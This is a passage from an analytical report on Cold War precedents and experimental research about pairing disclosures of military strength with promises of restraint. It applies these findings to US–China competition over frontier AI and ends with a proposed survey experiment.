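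| Cameras | No stated limit | No sharper than 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a lorry |
| Photographs | Each side would keep its own | Any member could get copies |
| What Washington could already see | Small parts of the Soviet Union | Most large military sites, by satellite |

Satellites had greatly reduced what Moscow could lose, but that alone doesn't explain why its position changed. When talks began in 1990, the United States had been photographing the Soviet Union from space for thirty years, yet Soviet negotiators still wanted to close some areas and restrict the cameras. Moscow had already accepted foreign inspectors at missile sites under a 1987 treaty, so it wasn't opposed to all intrusion.

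The talks moved quickly only after the failed coup of August 1991. The new Russian government wanted good relations with the West and was much less afraid of an American attack. It could also point to real arms cuts, which Molotov had demanded in 1955. These changes came within a few years of each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Better relations probably mattered most, because the agreement came just after they improved and the treaty began to fail when they worsened.

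The treaty came into force in 2002, and its members made more than 1,500 flights. Washington accused Russia of breaking the rules by restricting flights over Kaliningrad and along part of the Georgian border. It also accused Russia of using the photographs to help target American and European infrastructure. Khrushchev had made a similar objection to the original plan. The United States left in November 2020. Russia complained that the remaining members would not guarantee to keep their photographs from Washington, and it left in December 2021, two months before it invaded Ukraine.

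### The price of being seen

Transparency is a concession for the weaker side. The Soviet Union would have given up much of the secrecy that protected its bombers, while the United States would have revealed information that was mostly public already. If Washington asked Beijing today for equal openness about AI, China could also be giving up more, for instance by revealing how little computing power it has or which sites an attacker should hit. A stronger state that wants equal access may have to offer something else in return. In 1955 the obvious offer was a cut in forces, but American officials could not agree on how large a cut they would accept.

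An offer designed to be refused does not reassure a rival. The troop ceiling is better evidence for this than Open Skies, because Moscow would probably have rejected Open Skies even from a president it trusted completely. Washington had proposed the troop ceiling expecting a refusal, and when the Soviets accepted, they learned that the United States might abandon an offer once they agreed to it. Before making an offer, a government can ask what it would do if the rival accepted immediately. If the Soviets had accepted Open Skies in July 1955, the White House would first have had to ask Congress to change the law.

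## What happened when other governments paired strength with restraint?

The United States was better prepared for acceptance when it made an offer to the other great naval powers in November 1921, and they accepted most of it. The resulting treaty is the clearest success among six well-known cases in which a government displayed its strength and, with varying effort, promised restraint. The other five are Khrushchev's troop cuts of 1960, the American announcement of nuclear superiority in 1961, China's first nuclear test in 1964, President Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme of the 1980s and Gorbachev's troop cuts of 1988. The cases differ in what the government revealed, what it offered, how much the offer required it to give up and how its rival responded.

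### Ships that anyone could count

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan each had large programmes to build battleships and battle cruisers. US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a conference in Washington by naming the ships he wanted all three to scrap. Harding and Hughes (1921) argued in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* that one building programme inevitably led to another, so the only way out was to stop at once. The United States would give up 15 old ships and 15 new ones. The Spectator (1921) put the new ships at 618,000 tons when finished. The Tampa Times reported that the plan would destroy 66 ships across the three navies.

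| | Tonnage to scrap | Tonnage to keep | Share given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 845,740 | 500,650 | 63% |
| Britain | 583,375 | 604,450 | 49% |
| Japan | 448,928 | 299,700 | 60% |

These figures count unfinished ships as complete. On that basis, the United States was about to have the largest fleet in the world, and it offered to give up the most. Japan's fleet would have gone from 56% to 60% of the size of the American fleet. Atoms for Peace, by contrast, could have halved the Soviet arsenal while barely reducing the American one.

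Congress had voted for the ships in public, so Hughes disclosed very little about American strength, and the surprise was his offer. The United States was also giving up less than it seemed to be. It had already spent more than $330 million on the new ships and could not recover that money, and Congress was reluctant to pay for finishing them. The offer was also conditional, so if Britain and Japan had refused, the United States would have kept everything.

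Even so, an American government that wanted to dominate the western Pacific would have had good reason not to make this bargain. Japan asked for 70% of American tonnage and settled for 60% only when the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines. Without stronger bases there, the American fleet would have had great trouble fighting near Japan. The limit on fortifications, which Hughes hadn't proposed in his opening speech, did the most to reduce Japan's vulnerability.

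Hughes also had the rare advantage of knowing that Japan would accept 60% if he held out, because American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegates.

The powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922. Harding had put the Senate leaders of both parties, Henry Cabot Lodge and Oscar Underwood, on the American delegation, and ibiblio's copy of the treaty shows that the Senate approved it on 29 March. Eisenhower's officials had done nothing comparable before proposing Open Skies.

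Checking compliance was easy, since nobody could hide a battleship or build one quickly. Hughes's plan also required each government to tell the others when it began building a new ship or scrapped an old one. He left out aircraft because a country could easily convert commercial planes for naval use. Governments trying to limit AI have the same problem with systems that serve both civilian and military purposes.

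The restraint held for about fourteen years. Hughes had also proposed limits on the total tonnage of cruisers, but the treaty capped only the size of each cruiser, and the navies began competing in them instead. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Throughout the 1920s, the historian Ernest May recalls, people cited the conference as proof that bold risks could advance disarmament, but that was harder to argue by 1942.

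### Fewer soldiers and louder missiles

Khrushchev understood part of the security dilemma well. In *Copy of a Note from N. S. Khrushchev to the CPSU CC* (1959), he warned his colleagues that the Soviet Union's combination of nuclear missiles and the world's largest army frightened even foreigners who sincerely wanted disarmament. He proposed cutting between 1 and 1.5 million troops, whether or not the West did the same. He thought this was safe because the Soviet Union had enough missiles to "literally shock the entire world".

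On 14 January 1960, Nikita Khrushchev announced that Soviet forces would fall from 3,623,000 to 2,423,000, a cut of one third. In the same speech, according to a CIA analysis (1960), he claimed a substantial lead in missiles but conceded that the West might eventually catch up. Days later his defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, told officers in Moscow that the cuts would not reduce Soviet firepower. The Press' *Soviet Strength "Not Reduced"* (1960) reports Malinovsky as saying that his forces could wipe any attacker off the face of the earth.

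American officials disagreed about the tone. Boggs records in *Memorandum of Discussion at the 432d Meeting of the National Security Council* that CIA director Allen Dulles called the speech very tough, while Eisenhower thought it was not very tough at first glance and much the same as what Khrushchev had told him in person.

Khrushchev disclosed that the Soviet Union had fewer troops than the 4,265,000 the CIA had thought, and he promised to cut the number further. In *Some Implications of Khrushchev's Speech to the Supreme Soviet* (1960), the CIA accepted his figure as substantially correct and expected him to carry out the cut.

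Khrushchev's troop cut did little to reassure Washington, because it suited him anyway. The CIA estimated that releasing 1.2 million men would nearly solve the labour shortage that threatened his economic plan. It expected total military spending to rise slightly even so, because new weapons would cost more than the cut saved. It also thought the Soviet Union would be just as able to fight small wars near its borders. A Soviet leader planning to threaten the West with missiles could have made the same cut for the same reasons.

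Khrushchev may have suffered politically at home. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, he told the American ambassador that he had needed all his authority to persuade the military. But *MAD, not Marx* (Craig and Radchenko, 2018) reports that Soviet records of the decisive meeting show no opposition.

The cut also left alone the weapons Americans feared most. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 433d Meeting of the National Security Council* shows that, a week after the speech, Dulles accepted the troop reduction as real but said it would not change his estimates of Soviet long-range missiles. By Craig and Radchenko's count, the Soviet Union had only about a dozen of these missiles at the time, and some later counts are lower.

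Khrushchev considered an offer that might have worked better. On 1 February he told the Soviet leadership that they could propose to destroy all ballistic missiles, and insisted that he meant it. He hoped to make progress at the Paris summit in May, but the U-2 affair wrecked the summit. The Soviet Union did not put forward a plan for nuclear disarmament until June, when relations were already bad.

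The belief in a Soviet lead helped bring American missiles to Europe, according to Marine Corps University's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*. After taking office in January 1961, President Kennedy tripled the rate of building Polaris missile submarines and doubled the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. Kahan and Long (1972), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, add that he kept these plans even after his officials learned that the Soviet lead did not exist, in case the Soviets built a large force later. On 8 July 1961 Khrushchev suspended the Soviet troop cuts, which were about half complete, and blamed the Western build-up over Berlin (Real Time 1960s' *Tough Talk From Khrushchev*).

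### Washington calls the bluff

Kennedy's officials discovered within weeks of taking office that the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union. Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric later told the broadcaster WGBH that the White House was embarrassed when Defense Secretary Robert McNamara first admitted this to reporters, because Kennedy had campaigned on the opposite claim. By the autumn the administration wanted the world to know, and on 21 October 1961 Gilpatric gave the details to a business audience in Virginia.

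Time's *Our Real Strength* printed long extracts from Gilpatric's speech. Gilpatric said the United States had 600 heavy bombers, many more medium ones, and tens of thousands of vehicles for delivering nuclear weapons. Even after a surprise attack, he said, it could hit back at least as hard as the Soviets could strike first. He also said the American force was growing. He offered one sentence of reassurance, that the United States did not seek to settle disputes by violence, and soon added that it did not intend to be defeated.

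Soviet leaders already knew how few missiles they had, but Gilpatric showed them that Washington knew too. He told his audience that the Iron Curtain was not so impenetrable that Americans had to take the Kremlin's boasts at face value (Real Time 1960s' *Kennedy Spokesman Anyone Who Attacks U.S. Will Be Destroyed*). A disclosure like this leaves the rival more exposed even though neither side's weapons have changed, because the rival can no longer protect itself by bluffing.

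The administration had a sensible reason for giving the speech. Kahan and Long quote Roger Hilsman, a senior official, who said that Khrushchev would probably bring the world close to war over Berlin if he thought Americans still believed he was ahead in missiles. Gilpatric says in American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986) that the speech was also meant to persuade America's allies to build up their conventional forces. Kennedy read it beforehand, and several senior officials helped to write or edit it. None of them seems to have asked how Khrushchev would react to being shown so publicly to be behind.

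Khrushchev had dropped his deadline for a German peace treaty four days before the speech, so the speech shouldn't get credit for calming the Berlin crisis. Craig and Radchenko found that he had decided by early July to resume nuclear testing, so the Soviet test of a 50-megaton bomb nine days after the speech wasn't a reply to it either.

### Did the speech help cause the Cuban missile crisis?

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, within range of most American cities. The case for blaming American boasts of superiority starts with how much these missiles would have added to the Soviet Union's ability to strike the United States. The CIA's *The Soviet Missile Base Venture in Cuba* (1964) estimated that the Soviet Union would have had 60 to 70 intercontinental missiles at home by the end of 1962, and that 40 launchers in Cuba would have increased the number of missiles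 able to hit the United States by more than half. Khrushchev could not have built 40 more intercontinental missiles that quickly, however much he spent.

The timing is also consistent with Khrushchev having put missiles in Cuba to correct the strategic imbalance. The CIA thought that by autumn 1961 Moscow could see that American leaders knew they were ahead, meant to publicise it and intended to widen the gap. Malinovsky responded to Gilpatric's speech by accusing the United States of preparing a surprise nuclear attack. A Soviet source the CIA considered reliable said that by mid-January 1962 Khrushchev had decided to do his best to correct the imbalance within the year. Kahan and Long conclude that this was his main motive, and say most other analysts agreed.

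Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein later argued that American deterrence did more to provoke the Soviet Union than to restrain it in 1962, according to Publishers Weekly's review of their book, *We All Lost the Cold War*.

Soviet records released since the 1990s complicate this. Some historians who used them concluded that Khrushchev mainly wanted to save Fidel Castro's government from an American invasion. Craig and Radchenko put more weight on prestige. Khrushchev resented American missiles in countries bordering the Soviet Union, and in a letter to Kennedy in April 1961, six months before Gilpatric spoke, he had compared them to a possible Soviet base in Cuba.

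The evidence on Berlin also conflicts. The CIA's source said in January 1962 that frustration over Berlin was Khrushchev's biggest reason for wanting to correct the balance. But Craig and Radchenko cite a record of a leadership meeting on 8 January at which he seemed content with the situation there. The record is better evidence of what he told his colleagues, though he may not have told them everything.

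The CIA study also gives some support to the deterrence model. American superiority gave Khrushchev a reason to put missiles in Cuba, but the study argues that he also thought he could get away with it because Kennedy had seemed hesitant, holding back during the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in April 1961 and accepting the Berlin Wall.

Gilpatric's speech was probably one of several causes of the Cuban missile crisis. The American missile programme would have worried Moscow even without the speech, but the speech added to the pressure and offered nothing to reduce it. Kennedy ended the crisis in October 1962 by promising not to invade Cuba and secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey. Both concessions addressed grievances that Khrushchev had been voicing for at least a year.

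### A pause that Moscow could check

On 10 June 1963 Kennedy gave a very different speech at American University in Washington. He asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and announced talks in Moscow on a nuclear test ban. He also said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not.

When Kennedy paused atmospheric nuclear testing in 1963, he revealed no new strength, because the Cuban missile crisis had already shown plenty. The pause gave up little, since the United States had completed a long series of atmospheric tests the year before. But it took effect immediately, without waiting for a treaty, and the Soviets could check it themselves by sampling the air for fallout.

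Soviet newspapers printed the whole speech. Ten days later the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and on 5 August they and Britain signed a treaty banning all but underground nuclear tests. Later theorists treated this exchange as a model for moving towards peace by small reciprocal steps.

The improvement was real but brief. Clemens and Griffiths, who followed Soviet statements on disarmament, describe them as hardening from March to May 1963, restrained from June to October, and hardening again after that. Both countries kept testing underground, and by 1970 the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in intercontinental missiles. Khrushchev also had other reasons to be friendly that summer. The missile crisis had scared him, and he was close to an open break with China.

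### Promises for a future that the rival could not see

China exploded its first nuclear device, with a yield of about 22 kilotons, on 16 October 1964. The same day, it pledged never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances and called for a world summit to abolish them. Of the six cases, this comes closest to a textbook pairing of strength with restraint, because Beijing announced a frightening new capability and an unconditional promise together.

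China gave up almost nothing by making the pledge at the time. It had no missile that could reach the United States, and a first strike on either superpower would have been suicidal. An aggressive China would have made the same pledge as a restrained one, so Washington could not use it to judge China's intentions. President Lyndon Johnson dismissed the summit proposal and offered support to countries that China might threaten. In 1967 his administration justified a limited missile defence system largely by citing the threat from China.

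American officials did not panic, but China's pledge had little to do with that. A month before the test, they had discussed attacking China's nuclear sites and decided against it, at least for the time being. In late September they had also told the public that a test might be coming, which lessened the shock. India, which had lost a border war to China in 1962, reacted more strongly, and its government soon allowed scientists to begin studying nuclear explosives.

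China's conduct over the following decades made the pledge more convincing than it was in 1964. It kept a small arsenal, with only about twenty missiles able to reach the continental United States as late as the 1990s, and is thought to have stored most warheads separately from their missiles. Poverty and technical difficulties may explain some of this restraint. Now that China has at least 600 warheads and is building more, American analysts have become more doubtful about the pledge, though Beijing has never withdrawn it.

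On 23 March 1983 Reagan announced a research programme, later called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), to protect the United States from nuclear missiles. He soon added that America might share the technology with the Soviet Union, although the weapon did not exist.

Soviet leaders had reason to fear SDI. Suppose the Soviet Union had 10,000 warheads and an American shield could stop 1,000 of them. The shield would be nearly useless against a full Soviet attack, but if an American first strike destroyed 9,000 warheads on the ground, the shield could stop the rest. A partial defence is therefore most valuable to the side that shoots first, and Reagan's assurance that SDI was purely defensive did not address this worry.

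Reagan's offer to share missile defences might have reassured Gorbachev if he had believed it. In July 1986 Reagan wrote to him proposing that any country that wanted to deploy such defences after 1991 should first offer a plan to share them. When they met at Reykjavik in October, Gorbachev replied that the United States would not sell the Soviet Union oil equipment, machine tools or even machinery for dairies, and that giving away its most advanced military technology would amount to a second American revolution.

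Most historians think Reagan's offer was sincere. But he would leave office in January 1989, years before anyone could build a working shield, and no law or treaty would oblige his successors to share it. They would also have had a good military reason to refuse, because a country that has studied a defence up close can learn how to defeat it. Reagan gave up nothing by making the offer in 1986. A promise to share the benefits of a future AI system would have much the same weaknesses.

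At Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to abolish all their ballistic missiles. The talks failed because Gorbachev wanted SDI confined to the laboratory for ten years and Reagan would not agree. A few months later Gorbachev dropped this demand, partly because Soviet scientists such as Andrei Sakharov argued that cheap countermeasures could beat the shield. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed a treaty under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Reagan's offer to share SDI had not won Gorbachev's agreement, but learning that the shield was less of a threat than he had feared did.

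### Why a smaller troop cut worked better

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 within two years, without asking for anything in return. This was only about a tenth of its troops, but it reassured the West far more than Khrushchev's 1960 promise to cut a third.

Gorbachev chose cuts that would make it harder for the Soviet Union to launch the sudden tank attack across Germany that Western planners had worried about for forty years. He said he would withdraw and disband six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with assault-landing and river-crossing units, which an army needs mainly to attack. In all, the Soviet Union would remove 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft from Europe. A government planning an invasion would lose much more from these cuts than one that only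 wanted to defend itself.

| | Khrushchev, 1960 | Gorbachev, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Troops cut | 1.2 million | 500,000 |
| Share of Soviet forces | About 33% | About 10% |
| What the West feared most | Long-range missiles | A surprise tank attack |
| Effect of the plan on that threat | Missiles became more important | Fewer tanks and attack units near the border |
| Message sent alongside | A claimed lead in missiles | A call for defensive forces only |

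The disclosure came afterwards, on 30 January 1989, when the Soviet Union and its allies published detailed figures for their forces in Europe for the first time. They admitted to about 59,000 tanks, against some 31,000 for NATO. The disclosure revealed strength but was also reassuring, because it confirmed what Western governments had been saying for years and gave both sides something to negotiate about.

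The cuts also hurt Gorbachev politically at home. The chief of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, stepped down around the time of the speech. Gelman (1989), in *The Soviet Turn Toward Conventional Force Reduction*, describes a continuing struggle in Moscow over how far and how fast to cut, and how much more than NATO the Soviet Union should give up.

The American response was slow. President George H.W. Bush's administration spent its first months reviewing policy, and his national security adviser warned in January 1989 that the Cold War was not over. In May, Bush proposed limiting each superpower to 275,000 troops in Europe. A treaty signed in November 1990 limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks, which required far deeper cuts from the Soviet side.

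By then other events had done more than the speech to convince the West. Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, and in 1989 they stayed in their barracks while the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell. An aggressive Soviet leader would hardly have given up Eastern Europe to look harmless. The troop cuts helped make those revolutions possible by leaving fewer forces to stop them, but no Western government could have known that in December 1988.

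### What the successful offers had in common

| Case | What the sender revealed | What it offered | What the offer cost | How the rival responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes, 1921 | Little that was secret | To scrap 30 ships if others scrapped theirs | The prospect of the world's largest fleet | Accepted most of it within three months |
| Khrushchev, 1960 | The size of his army, and a false missile lead | To cut 1.2 million troops | Little, since it freed workers for industry | Believed the cut and built more missiles |
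| Gilpatric, 1961 | That Washington knew it was ahead | Almost nothing | Nothing | Put missiles in Cuba, probably in part for this reason |
| Kennedy, 1963 | Nothing new | To stop atmospheric tests while others did | Little | Signed a test ban in eight weeks |
| China, 1964 | A working nuclear device | Never to use nuclear weapons first | Little at the time | The United States dismissed it |
| Reagan, 1983–86 | A research programme | To share a future missile shield | Nothing until the shield existed | Gorbachev did not believe him |
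| Gorbachev, 1988 | Figures for forces in Europe, weeks later | To cut 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks | Much of his ability to attack NATO by surprise | Caution, then negotiated cuts |

Restraint could work without a large sacrifice, and a large sacrifice did not guarantee success. Kennedy's pause in nuclear testing gave up little and led to a treaty, while Khrushchev's enormous troop cut achieved very little. The offers that worked limited something the rival worried about, such as an American fleet operating from bases near Japan's coast or the Soviet tanks facing NATO. In 1960 Khrushchev cut troops, which Americans were already less concerned about, while advertising the threat that worried them more.

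The governments that succeeded also offered restraint that their rivals could observe. Other governments could see battleships being scrapped, detect fallout from nuclear tests and count tank divisions as they left. China's promise in 1964 and Reagan's in 1986 were about what a government would do years later with a weapon its rival could not inspect. China could build a record of keeping its word, but that took decades.

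A third, less encouraging pattern is that in every success the rival was already tired of competing. Japan's navy was taking about a third of the national budget by 1921, Khrushchev wanted relief after the missile crisis, and Western governments welcomed a chance to spend less on tanks. In the model used earlier, racing was already a burden for them, so it took less reassurance to stop them. A rival that thinks AI will make it rich may not see racing as a burden.

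These governments also had financial reasons for restraint. Congress did not want to pay for Hughes's ships, and the Soviet economy could no longer support Gorbachev's army. This makes it hard to tell whether the rival responded to the signal or just saw that the sender could not afford to go on. Economic pressure can also weaken a signal, because a state that disarms to save money may rearm when its economy recovers, as some of Bush's advisers suspected the Soviet Union would.

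Six cases, or seven if Kennedy's speech is counted separately, are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Historians remember them because something dramatic followed, so the list leaves out disclosures that rivals quietly ignored and offers that produced no result. Leaders' aims also changed over time. Khrushchev frightened Washington in 1960 but agreed to the test ban in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had taught both sides a good deal.

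The biggest gap in these precedents is that no government revealed a large, unexpected lead while also accepting a limit on its use that required a substantial sacrifice, which is what pairing disclosure with reassurance would require for frontier AI. Hughes, Kennedy and Gorbachev succeeded with strength that their rivals already knew about, so they did not have to calm a fear they had just created. China announced an alarming new capability together with a promise, but it was the weaker side and gave up little by making that promise.

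## How do people respond to conciliatory moves in experiments?

Experiments can test combinations that no government has tried. Researchers can tell one randomly chosen group about a rival's promise, tell another group nothing about it, and compare their responses. So far they have mostly studied promises and concessions without disclosures of strength, using students or members of the public in place of governments.

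### Concessions in laboratory games

In the 1960s, researchers began testing the psychologist Charles Osgood's idea that rivals could reduce tension through small concessions announced in advance. Pilisuk and Skolnick (1968), in *Inducing Trust*, had students play a simplified arms race against a programmed opponent. Small, honestly announced concessions from the opponent encouraged the students to cooperate. Svenn Lindskold reviewed the research in 1978 and judged that it broadly supported Osgood. People cooperated more when the other side announced a friendly step and then took it.

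Some of these games also let the conciliatory player punish the other. This is a little like combining reassurance with strength, but the players knew about the punishment from the rules rather than learning of it during the game.

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's theory, in which restrained states prove their restraint by taking a moderate risk early on, in a laboratory. They recruited 321 people at Purdue University, nearly all of them undergraduates, who produced 8,046 observations over 18 sessions. Before each game, players learned their own type and the chance that their partner was restrained, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. The stakes at the first meeting ranged from a fifth to twice those at the second. Between the two meetings, players guessed their partner's type and earned 50 cents if they were right.

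In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, the theory predicted that two restrained players would always cooperate at the second meeting, but they cooperated much less often. Across all levels of trust, their highest cooperation rate was just over 40%, which occurred when the stakes of the first meeting were 60% of those of the second. High trust raised the highest rate to 54%. With low trust, restrained pairs failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time, even at the intermediate stakes that should have suited them.

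The theory's predictions about how signals work were more accurate. At the lowest stakes, fewer than 60% of the players who cooperated first were restrained, so cooperating first was weak evidence of restraint. At the highest stakes, nearly 85% of those who cooperated first were restrained, but most restrained players would not risk doing so.

Many players were too pessimistic about cooperating. When a restrained player would have gained by cooperating first, 43.4% of choices were refusals. With high trust and 60% stakes, for example, cooperating earned an average of 91 cents and refusing earned 65. Seeing a partner cooperate raised the refusers' trust by 19 percentage points, compared with 25 points for restrained players who had cooperated themselves. The refusers guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for the cooperators. Behaviour hardly changed with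 practice over a session.

A change of 19 to 25 points would have been enough for the rival in the earlier worked example, which had to lower its estimate of aggression from 40% to 25%. It would be far too small for a rival that started at 70%. The comparison is rough because these players risked about a dollar, while a government would be risking its survival. The players also couldn't talk to each other, and neither had a secret advantage to reveal.

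### The people who need reassurance most

The same costly signal can convince one person and leave another unmoved. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) ran two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Costly signals had the most effect on the people who needed reassurance least, and they pushed opinions further apart.

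If Chinese officials respond in the same way, an American limit on AI that involved a sacrifice could win over those who already favoured restraint and do little for those pressing for a crash programme. The limit might still matter if it gave supporters of restraint a better argument. But in the Iran case Americans were judging concessions by a much weaker country, whereas Chinese officials would be judging a stronger one, and a mistake could do China more harm.

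Experiments have also examined whether voters would hold a leader to a promise of restraint. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, asked Americans about a president who promised to stay out of a foreign conflict and then entered it. The president lost support, though less than one who threatened to fight and then backed down. A promise of restraint therefore has some force, but less than a threat. The promise in the survey was also made to Americans, not to an adversary.

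The public in the receiving country also matters, because its government may want to respond with restraint without looking weak. According to *Faculty members*, a University of Hong Kong page on its researchers' work, an experiment during the US–China trade war found that backing down did less political damage to Beijing when de-escalation was described in ways that let the Chinese public see it as a win. But the United States could undo this effect by using the same descriptions, even when it was the one backing down. An American president who boasted about winning an AI agreement could therefore make it harder for Beijing to keep the agreement.

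### Seeing the other side's point of view

Empathy seems like an obvious solution to the security dilemma. People who don't notice how threatening their own country looks may only need to imagine how the other country sees it.

In 2024 Kertzer, Brutger and Quek published an experiment that asked members of the public in China and the United States to take the other side's perspective. They found the kind of thinking that drives the security dilemma in both countries, and more of it among the Chinese respondents. Taking the other side's perspective changed the policies people preferred, but often towards escalation. One likely reason is that people who already think the other side is hostile imagine hostile thoughts when they put themselves in its place.

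Other evidence is slightly more favorable to empathy. *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes* reports three waves of a survey experiment with 6,292 respondents, in which prompting people to consider an issue from another country's perspective modestly raised support for cooperating with China or India on climate change or nuclear non-proliferation. The effect appeared only among people with weak ties to a political party. Cooperation on these topics may also be easier to support than restraint on military AI, because it involves a shared project rather than tolerance of a rival's weapon.

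Abbe (2026), a monograph for American security officials, likewise warns that perspective-taking can amplify a conflict. A discloser takes a considerable risk if it relies on its rival to infer its good intentions. It would do better to offer a limit that makes sense even to a rival that assumes the worst about the discloser.

### Has anyone tested strength and reassurance together?

Experiments have hardly tested disclosure of strength combined with reassurance. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) comes closest. It examines how a state's power and reputation affect whether others believe its promise not to hurt them if they comply. Like Schelling's account of coercion, it combines strength with reassurance. Patell and Guest cite the study for its finding that a reputation for restraint makes reassurance more credible. But a state whose strength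 is already known is in a different position from one that has just revealed something its rival did not know about.

Being strong can also make people feel more threatened. In *The Damocles Delusion*, survey respondents in China and the United States imagined leading a country while a neighbour acquired nuclear weapons. Those who led a powerful country found the neighbour more threatening than did those who led a weaker one. In China, feeling powerful strengthened the effect of people's existing beliefs that others were aggressive. In the United States, it made people more averse to losses and gave them a greater sense of urgency. A 2020 survey of Russian elites showed the same pattern.

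A government that has just demonstrated a large lead may therefore become more alarmed by its rival's efforts to catch up, and more tempted to drop the restraint it promised. This is a psychological version of the type shift problem. The experiments didn't include any reassurance, so they can't show whether a promise would have calmed the weaker country's leaders.

| Study | Who took part | What the researchers examined | Was there a show of strength? |
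|---|---|---|---|
| Yoder and Haynes | 321 people, mostly students | Cooperation at different stakes and levels of trust | No |
| Kertzer and colleagues | American public | Responses to costly signals from Iran | No |
| Kertzer, Brutger and Quek | Chinese and American publics | Taking the other side's perspective | Not as a disclosure joined to a promise |
| Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro | Survey respondents | Power, reputation and belief in assurances | Yes, but as a known fact about the state |
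| *The Damocles Delusion* | Chinese and American respondents | How powerful people felt | Yes, but with no reassurance |

### From students to governments

Students playing for a dollar may respond differently from Chinese leaders. Political scientists have checked how much this matters by running the same experiments on both elites and the public. Kertzer compared 162 such pairs of results and concluded that political scientists overstate the difference between the two groups. Many of the gaps in political attitudes came from elites' characteristics, such as age or education, rather than their expertise in foreign affairs.

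The most relevant study of elites is Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), which gave members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, a scenario containing costly signals of resolve. Both sunk costs and tied hands affected the lawmakers' judgements, as they did the public's. The lawmakers' general outlook on foreign policy affected how credible they found the signals more than their military or political experience did. This supports the finding about Iran that a signal's audience matters as much as its cost. But the Knesset study tested signals of willingness to fight, and lawmakers who believe a costly threat may still distrust a promise that is just as costly.

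Yoder and Haynes think their results with students could understate or overstate how well reassurance works. Real policymakers may be more rational, which would bring reassurance closer to Kydd's hopeful predictions. But many of the students were economics majors, who probably understood the game better than most people would. An earlier study they cite found that military officers were less willing than students to do nothing and gathered less information before deciding. Together, those tendencies would be worrying in a government that had just learned of a rival's new capability.

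Governments also decide in groups. In a large experiment published in 2025, Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Holmes found that groups initially rated an adversary's resolve higher than individuals did, and then changed their estimate less in response to new information. If groups judge intentions the same way, reassurance will have less effect when it comes after a committee has discussed a frightening disclosure than when it accompanies the disclosure.

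Group discussion doesn't remove people's biases either. Kertzer, Holmes and two colleagues ran three group experiments on tendencies that make people more hawkish, including *reactive devaluation* (thinking less of an offer because a rival made it). Groups were as biased as individuals, with or without a leader, and diverse groups were no less biased than groups of similar people.

Jost, Kertzer and colleagues found a similar pattern in historical records of 2,685 foreign policy discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Aggressive choices grew more likely as hawks became more dominant in the discussion, even after allowing for the president's own views. How a government responds to reassurance may therefore depend on which advisers take part.

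Time to think could also matter. In four studies, including an experiment that hurried people's decisions, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer found that people favour standing firm and retaliating when they rely on quick intuition, and diplomacy when they think carefully. Giving a rival only days to respond to a disclosure is therefore a poor way to get a calm response.

The job of intelligence services is to doubt what rivals tell them. Keren Yarhi-Milo's archival study *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) found that they judged intentions mainly from military capabilities, while political leaders relied more on their personal impressions. If a state discloses a new AI system along with a promise of restraint, the rival's analysts could therefore focus on the system while their leaders focus on the promise. A limit that visibly reduces what the system can do to the rival has a better chance of reassuring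 both.

### A test of the pairing

Four groups would be enough for a direct test. One would read that the rival government had disclosed a powerful AI system, another that it had accepted a limit on its AI, a third that it had done both, and a fourth that it had done neither. Researchers would run the experiment in China and the United States, and respondents in each country would read about the other country's government.

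The disclosure has to surprise respondents. They might first read that experts think AI is two years away from a certain ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks within hours. The disclosure groups would then read that the rival has already demonstrated it. The limit should be specific and require the rival to give something up, for instance by letting foreign inspectors confirm that the system has no access to military networks. Both groups that read about the limit should see the same wording.

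Participants would then estimate how strong the rival's AI is, how likely the rival is to use it against their country, and how much harm that would do. They would also say whether their own government should speed up its programme even if that meant less safety testing. Asking about intentions and harm separately would show whether the limit made people trust the rival more or just feel less vulnerable.

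Suppose the share who want to speed up came out as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | No limit | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 40% | 34% |
| Disclosure | 60% | 48% |

The limit would reduce support for racing by 12 points after a disclosure and by 6 without one. A government that had to disclose would be wise to add the limit, but one with a choice would do better to disclose nothing, because disclosure with the limit leaves support 8 points higher than silence does. An experiment that compared only the two disclosure groups would not show this increase, so the combination would look like a success.

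Detecting a 12-point difference with the usual 80% chance takes about 270 people in each group, and the 8-point difference takes about 610. Showing that the limit works better after a disclosure than without one requires detecting a 6-point gap between two differences, which takes nearly 2,200 people in each group, or about 8,700 in each country.

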